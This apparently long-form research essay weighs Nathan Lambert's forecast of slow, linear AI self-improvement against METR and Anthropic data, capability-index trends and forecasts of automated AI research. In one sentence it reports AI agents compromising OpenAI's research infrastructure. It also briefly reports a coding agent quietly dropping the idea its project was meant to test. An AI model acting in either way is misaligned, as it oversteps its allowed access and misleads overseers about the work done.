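Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Claude now has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions half the time overall only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. If a tenth were detours, the judge would prefer its suggestions about a quarter of the time.

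The improvement over time is better evidence against Lambert. A gain of 13 percentage points in five months is probably more than chance, even with only 129 moments. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. But the test covers small decisions within an investigation that a person had already chosen, and Anthropic reports that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals.

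Trehan and Chopra had AI take on more of the process. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro came up with ideas by combining pairs of papers, planned the experiments, and judged the results, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote the code. People helped choose four ideas to pursue, and three of the projects failed. The fourth produced a paper about why one method of detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) doesn't work. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science, a new conference that required AI first authors.

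Some failures showed a lack of persistence. One project was supposed to combine tree search with a world model, a learned simulation of an environment. The training run hit a time limit after only 1 percent of its steps, so the coding agent switched to a simpler standard method and dropped the idea the project was meant to test. Other failures showed poor judgement. The agents ran an experiment with a single random seed, and they kept testing a hypothesis when their baseline model was performing 95 percent below established results.

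This study covers only four ideas and uses models from mid-2025, so it is a case study rather than a measurement. Its findings about failures of persistence are probably the most out of date. Trehan and Chopra cite a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for a leading model in November 2025, whereas METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours.

Poor judgement seems to have lasted longer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, employees made several early claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had competently carried out an approach that a person had specified.

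The physicist Matthew Schwartz describes a similar experience in other sciences in *Claude-shaped science* (2026), a guest post for Anthropic. He let Claude look for problems that suited it, and it found connections between his calculations and ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were correct but unremarkable until he brought in experts from those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

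John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thinks gaps like these explain why growth isn't already explosive. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked him what could still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Schulman answered that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but then becomes limited by its weaker judgement and because it can't check itself well. He expects this cycle to repeat but can't say how many times.

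### Lambert's missing third stage

In his 2026 essay, Lambert credits AI with much more ability than he did in his reply to Greenblatt. He accepts that AI will automate engineering and then basic model research, but he sees no equally simple route to a third stage, in which AI would discover new paradigms. His examples at Interconnects are world models and continual learning, where a model keeps learning from its work after training.

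In October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that he had often been surprised to hear top researchers predict that AI would outdo them within a few years. He concluded that they were extrapolating from AI's rapid gains in engineering, where results such as training speed per chip or cost per answer are easy to measure. He thinks AI could automate pretraining research in 2–3 years, at least the parts that choose architectures and data for "our current class of models". But he doesn't expect this to make the models very different in nature.

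Lambert now accepts most of what Greenblatt said about the superhuman coder and much of what he said about the researcher. Their remaining disagreement is about whether AI can move beyond the current class of models.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic counter that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that work. In their view, progress would therefore compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste.

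That depends on how long each paradigm lasts. Suppose people find a new one every three years, and a laboratory needs those three years to get most of the value out of it. If AI makes the laboratory's work ten times as fast, it finishes in under four months and then waits 32 months for the next paradigm. Progress would come in short bursts, but the average pace over several paradigms would hardly change. This is probably the strongest argument for Lambert's forecast, and it fits his picture of successive S-curves.

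The weak point is the assumption that people would keep finding new paradigms at the same rate as before. They could test far more ideas if each experiment took a tenth of the effort. But Lambert doesn't expect faster experiments to make people much faster at forming hypotheses or understanding results.

But this limit applies to people, who no longer do the research in Greenblatt's scenario. An AI researcher could act on a result that no human understood. For the limit to still apply, Lambert would have to show that AI is also slow to understand results, or that companies will refuse to let research go beyond what their staff understand. Companies do have a reason to refuse, as OpenAI found in July when its agents compromised its research infrastructure.

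Even AI systems that do AI research better than every human could run into a different limit. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the AI company Baseten, described the usual argument to Patel. In that argument, once an agent is even 0.1 percent better than all humans at AI research, a company can run hundreds of thousands of fast copies, which is enough to overcome every other bottleneck. O'Neill thinks a lot depends on how far today's recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

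### Is mathematics an exception or a precedent?

In his April 2025 essay, Lambert quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking Anthropic's Dario Amodei why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Lambert wrote that the same applied to AI research. Patel now considers his question answered, at least for mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 they solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

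In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results, some on problems that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades on. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) recounts that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof in theoretical computer science. It settled a question that researchers had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the problem of whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find.

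The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticises people who respond to such results by choosing a harder test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Some of this criticism applies to Lambert, who had used the lack of discoveries as evidence. But his main test hasn't changed since 2025, when he already doubted that optimising narrow signals would produce the kind of idea that led people to train GPT-3 or o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

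Lambert treats mathematics as an exception because in most other fields answers are only partly checkable.

Patel accepts that in mathematics, AI has progressed more at tasks like finding counterexamples than at building theories. He quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open profound new fields. But Patel thinks this matters less in machine learning. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, and they value many conjectures mostly for the theories a proof might inspire. An AI company wants a model that costs less to train or performs better, and it can use a method that nobody understands. Working through thousands of plausible ideas would therefore be far more valuable to the company than to mathematicians.

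In a talk at OpenAI, *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) imagined a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway. He stressed that this wasn't a prediction. Such a stall is easier to imagine in a field whose purpose is human understanding than in one whose goal is better models.

Patel also argues that paradigms are less mysterious than Lambert suggests. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years before it was published in 2017. Researchers had already identified its main ingredient, attention, as a way to pass information across long sequences. Current AI is good at persistently searching for connections between known ideas, and a search with small models might have found the transformer. Even in Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale experiments,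 a modern transformer was well ahead of the older LSTM design, although the first transformers would have had a smaller lead.

This looks easier in hindsight because Douglas knows which of the many ideas available in 2015 to combine. An agent at the time would have had to test many combinations that led nowhere. In mathematics, a bad attempt mostly takes thinking time, because a computer can often check a proof with very little computation. Testing an idea in machine learning requires an experiment, and the results are noisy. For example, some apparent improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun disappeared when METR tested them again.

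In another objection to Patel's essay, Cindy Wu argued on X that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can improve on without gaming them. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that good measures already exist. Loss on unseen text has guided pretraining all along. Others, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, don't depend on any one paradigm. He added that narrow targets have produced general methods before. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, and researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

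The video-game measure weakens Lambert's case, because learning quickly from new experience is a large part of what he means by continual learning. If a lab can measure how quickly a model learns this way, agents can try to improve it. Loss is a worse answer to Wu, because a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model.

Patel and Lambert agree that data is important but draw opposite conclusions. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. Lambert had already cited a saying that machine learning has no new ideas, only new datasets, and predicted that AI would struggle with data. But Patel reports that most of the gains came from better filtering and better ways to make synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers can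 do both without expertise in other fields, so he expects automated researchers to manage it too.

### What would decide between them?

Lambert has said that "foundational, imagination-based AI breakthroughs" would change his mind. He would then see self-improvement as less predictable and possibly unstable, and no longer mainly as a tool for sustaining progress. To count, such a breakthrough would have to work in a full-scale model, and its main idea would have to come from an AI. The second condition is hard to check from outside. After the early claims about Mythos Preview, a laboratory would need to publish a timeline of who suggested what.

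Researchers could also test AI on discoveries that people have already made. Patel suggests training a model only on text from before 1700 and seeing how quickly it works out general relativity. A test closer to the dispute would train a model on text and code from before 2017, give it a modest budget for experiments, and see whether it comes up with the transformer. Success would be strong evidence for Patel, but failure wouldn't prove much, because the model would have less text to learn from and would be weaker than today's.

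A cheaper option is to improve Anthropic's test of research decisions. The company could pick moments at random, include decisions about which project to start, and run both the human's choice and the model's. Measured results would then replace the opinion of another copy of Claude. The forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly argues that existing data are too weak to settle what the returns to research are in general, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward.

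The labs' own progress will also provide evidence. If mathematics is an exception, the current speed-up should fade as AI uses up the improvements available within today's methods, and return when people find the next paradigm. If mathematics is a precedent, AI should find that paradigm itself, and progress need not slow in between.

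## What does Lambert predict, and how do other forecasts compare?

Lambert seldom gives dates or probabilities for his predictions, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. His recent essays do give some dates, mostly for when he thinks AI will take over certain work. Several are close to the dates that people who expect a fast takeoff give for similar work. He disagrees with them mainly about what will happen afterwards.

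### Lambert's predictions since March

In March, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that lossy self-improvement would last "a few years" and that the trend would look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, but saw no fundamental change that would make progress take off. He was less sure which new tasks AI would master that year, apart from coding and operating a computer through typed commands. The biggest new one turned out to be research mathematics.

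On 19 September, Lambert kept this forecast but described his uncertainty as high, and said that "imagination-based" breakthroughs would make him revise it. Three weeks later, Lambert was more specific:

- Within a few years, AI will be better than any person at the engineering needed to train and run models on large clusters of chips.
- Within a few years, agents will help models run at close to the maximum speed that the chips allow.
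- AI could automate pretraining research in 2–3 years, at least for choosing the architectures and data of current kinds of model.
- The cost of a given level of intelligence will fall near-exponentially, perhaps faster than it has recently.
- None of this will lead to general superintelligence, and AI may not become superhuman in economically valuable ways outside mathematics and coding.

Lambert's forecast that costs will fall is his safest. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is already falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Lambert thinks companies will make the easy savings within a few years. After that, they would have to design chips and models together, which takes longer but could make models cheaper by further orders of magnitude.

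The pretraining forecast is a bigger concession. In March, Lambert wrote that language models wouldn't take jobs from top AI researchers any time soon. By October, he thought they could automate a large part of those researchers' work by 2029. He can hold both views because he expects people to spend their time on ideas instead, and thinks good ideas will become much more valuable than good execution. But his argument now depends more heavily on AI being unable to find the next paradigm, since he expects it to do much of the other work.

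That part of his view hasn't changed. On 2 December, four weeks after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Lambert was still discussing the limits of RSI with his co-host Florian Brand in *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026). "A few years" from March 2026 is around 2029, which is also the date of his pretraining forecast. If AI has automated that research by then and the models still aren't improving much faster, he will have been right about something many people in the field doubt.

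### Linear on which scale?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an obvious scale for testing whether progress is linear. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. But the index works somewhat like a logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a model gains about 4.5 points each time its effective compute doubles, so 14 points a year is a little over three doublings a year.

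The table shows what three years of steady progress would look like on three scales. The last column starts from an illustrative time horizon of one hour and uses METR's finding that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days.

| Years | Gain in ECI | Effective compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 14 | 8.6 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 28 | 75 | 48 hours |
| 3 | 42 | 645 | 328 hours |

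The ECI would rise in a straight line while the tasks agents can complete would grow from an hour's work to about two months' work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for trends in the logarithms of time horizons, and a straight line on that scale means exponential growth in hours.

When Lambert predicts straight-line growth, he seems to mean a steady rise in what the best models can do, with each step costing several times as much as the last. In September he described AI help as a tool for sustaining progress while scaling gets exponentially more expensive. He can't mean that everything about AI will grow in a straight line, because he expects costs to fall near-exponentially, and a laboratory with a fixed budget could then run near-exponentially more agents.

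The ECI is a fair test of that claim. Lambert mentioned it in the December podcast as one way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, but he hasn't named it as his measure of a takeoff.

Even so, a straight line on the ECI would confirm Lambert's prediction as worded, but would be evidence only against a takeoff that keeps speeding up. As the last row of the table shows, it would still allow changes fast enough that most people would call them explosive.

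### Has the line bent upwards?

Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. Extended to 12 November, the line reaches 168, and the 90 percent interval for the next record runs from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the new score as above the trend that preceded GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the new record.

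One score at the edge of the interval could be luck, but the recent rate also looks unusual. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, almost exactly on the line. The record rose 11.5 points over the next five months, a rate of about 27 points a year and about twice what the line predicts. This rate is very rough because each score could easily be off by 3 points. It fits METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, but the two aren't independent because METR's finding partly relied on an internal version of the same index.

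These scores are evidence against Lambert's view that AI mainly helps to sustain the existing pace. They are weaker evidence about whether progress will be linear, because progress could speed up and then continue at a constant rate. The rate has changed before, from about 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

In April, Epoch AI compared eight curves for the growth of AI ability over time, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. It fitted each curve to earlier results and checked how well it predicted the next six months. On three of four measures of ability, the best predictions came from using one line for models without reasoning and another for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the rate of growth.

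This history and the fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, both fit Lambert's picture of successive S-curves. That measure allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on that kind of task. But it includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

The slope has risen from 6 points a year to 14 and now perhaps to 27, which is a problem for Lambert. Someone could describe even an exponential as a series of straight lines by drawing a new one after each acceleration. For his forecast to hold on this scale, the slope has to stop rising fairly soon.

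The index could also overstate how useful the models are becoming. Hong (2026) tried its two top scorers on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and both fell short. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

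### What other people expect

Forecasters often date different events, so their answers can look further apart than they are. The table converts their answers to calendar years.

The answers from John Schulman, Charlie O'Neill and Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, come from a September interview by Patel. Lambert had GPT-6 Astra summarise what they said about dates, so some details may be wrong. Patel's own forecast comes from his November essay on mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil gave his in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Lambert quotes the forecast from Richard Ngo, another AI researcher.

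| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats people at all of AI research | 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | About 2028 |
| Schulman | AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | About 2028 |
| Lambert | AI automates pretraining research for current kinds of model | 2028–2029 |
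| Schulman | AI beats top experts at all computer-based work | 2029–2030 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Millidge | AI beats top experts in the areas laboratories focus on | About 2031 |
| O'Neill | AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | 2031–2036 |
| O'Neill | AI beats top experts at all computer-based work | 2031–2036 |
| Ngo | Superintelligence | Not before late 2034 |
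| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

Lambert's date for pretraining research is only slightly later than OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. OpenAI's goal is broader, a system that advances deep learning and alignment more generally, but people would stay in charge in both cases. If both events happen on time, Lambert and OpenAI could each claim to have been right.

Ngo comes closest to putting a date on Lambert's forecast. He expects people who predict an intelligence explosion within a few years to be wrong about superintelligence, but thinks change will be so fast that it will feel as if they were right. Lambert says this closely matches his own view. The forecast is reasonable, but it means neither man would treat a few years of startling progress as evidence against his view.

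Erdil's median of 2040 is the latest date in the table, but he also gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lambert hasn't given a comparable probability, so we can't tell whether his "high uncertainty" means 5 percent or 30 percent.

Lambert agreed with most of what the three researchers in Patel's interview said about current methods, so he was surprised when they ended by predicting superhuman AI within years. Schulman's forecast depends on models learning on the job and over much longer periods. Lambert counts continual learning among the new paradigms he sees no simple path to. People who agree about today's models can therefore make forecasts many years apart if only some of them expect researchers to solve this problem soon.

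When Patel asked why 2036 might not be full of superintelligent machines, Millidge described a scenario similar to Lambert's. AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment but never generalise well to the real world. Millidge thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation.

The order of O'Neill's forecasts also supports Lambert's case. O'Neill expects AI to do ordinary remote office work in a year or two, but thinks it will take 5–10 years to make AI researchers ten times as productive, because researchers still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next, a bottleneck Lambert also sees.

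But according to Cotra, Anthropic employees already informally report a roughly twelvefold productivity gain. Either the event O'Neill forecast happened at least five years early at one company, or the employees are measuring something else. Productivity forecasts are of little use until people agree on how to measure productivity.

Lambert also objects that roles such as "remote worker" and "AI researcher" describe human abilities, while AI has a very different mix of strengths. He expects AI to spread slowly through the tasks in each job, with a long tail that it can't do, rather than cross a threshold on one day. He would rather forecast specific, measurable tasks. His October list does this for engineering and cost, but "general superintelligence" is as vague as the terms he objects to.

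### Extrapolations from Anthropic's figures

Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's index of how much AI research Claude leads. Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

This reading of the index isn't especially aggressive. If the share rose from 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, and followed an ordinary S-curve towards 100 percent, it would pass 90 percent by February 2027. The weak assumption is that the curve will approach 100 percent. If Lambert is right that some research needs a kind of judgement that models lack, the curve could flatten well below that, and the data up to 26 percent would not show where.

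Cotra goes further and argues that, if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This calculation assumes that each speed-up leads to another, which Lambert denies. Still, Cotra's argument means that Lambert's forecast could look wrong much sooner than 2029. If Anthropic's pace doubles again by the end of 2027 without a matching rise in compute, it will be very hard to argue that AI only keeps progress steady.

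Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated" progress as twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors in November that it might be about to meet this definition, and Cotra thinks it already has.

### What 25 researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) offer a wider view of opinion, though from a year earlier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40–60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether the process would feed back on itself, whether to expect an intelligence explosion,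 and what companies and governments should do.

Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limited computing power. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Lambert's view that self-improvement is real but may not lead to explosive growth was therefore already common among people who had thought about the subject.

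Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw large obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. One doctoral student made an argument close to Lambert's about the third stage: nobody can reliably recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance, so it is difficult to train a model to produce one.

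The study by Field and colleagues can't show how common these views are across AI research as a whole. They invited 182 people, and most didn't take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and personal contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers, so people worried about AI are probably over-represented. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers into them for the charts. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that eventually needs no human help, and someone could expect that without expecting a fast takeoff.

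### Is the alarm cultural, or do insiders know more?

Lambert suspects that much of the alarm at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from their surroundings, and he thinks San Francisco's competitive AI culture amplifies any concern. He writes that employees were already anxious a year ago and that working alongside thousands of productive agents was bound to make them more anxious. He recalls loud safety debates in 2023 and 2024 about risks that didn't arrive when predicted, and says that reasoning from recent incidents to human extinction "feels very religious". But he grants that the labs may have seen frightening breakthroughs that they haven't published.

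The interviews support part of this. People at the leading companies told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed recursive improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Some said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for these companies. Sceptics added that companies with investors to please have a reason to exaggerate.

Culture can also bias academics towards scepticism. One academic called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and another participant said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion there risked looking like a crackpot. Discounting the laboratories' views because of their culture would therefore mean discounting the universities' views as well. People inside the companies also had a non-cultural reason for their confidence, because they had watched earlier objections fail one after another.

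On 22 September, Lambert told JS Denain of Epoch AI that people at the laboratories seemed more frightened than the public information justified, and that he was more interested in evidence than in how cultures change. Denain also doubted that insiders had seen any one thing that would justify much more alarm, but he thought the public evidence was already enough to take the feedback loop seriously.

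Insiders had important unpublished evidence at the time, including the estimate of just under two in Anthropic's private August risk report. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump with no change in the rate. The company's unreleased models make this argument much harder to defend. He thinks outsiders should have taken the insiders' alarm as a sign of what the unpublished data showed.

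The reaction to METR's report also counts against a purely cultural explanation. METR's staff and Ryan Greenblatt belong to the community that worries most about this, yet they predicted too little acceleration. If the community's culture inflated expectations, they should have predicted too much.

This doesn't mean that insiders have seen the kind of breakthrough Lambert has in mind. The evidence we know about shows faster progress, but it doesn't show that AI has invented a new paradigm. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers, which could mean a major discovery but could just as well mean ordinary trade secrets.

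Outsiders may remain in this position. In the interviews, half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. OpenAI, however, has begun to publish more about its own pace. Its November report, the company's second on research acceleration, includes an internal version of the ECI as one measure of output. If more companies regularly published such measures and let outsiders check them, people would have less need to guess from the mood of the companies' employees.
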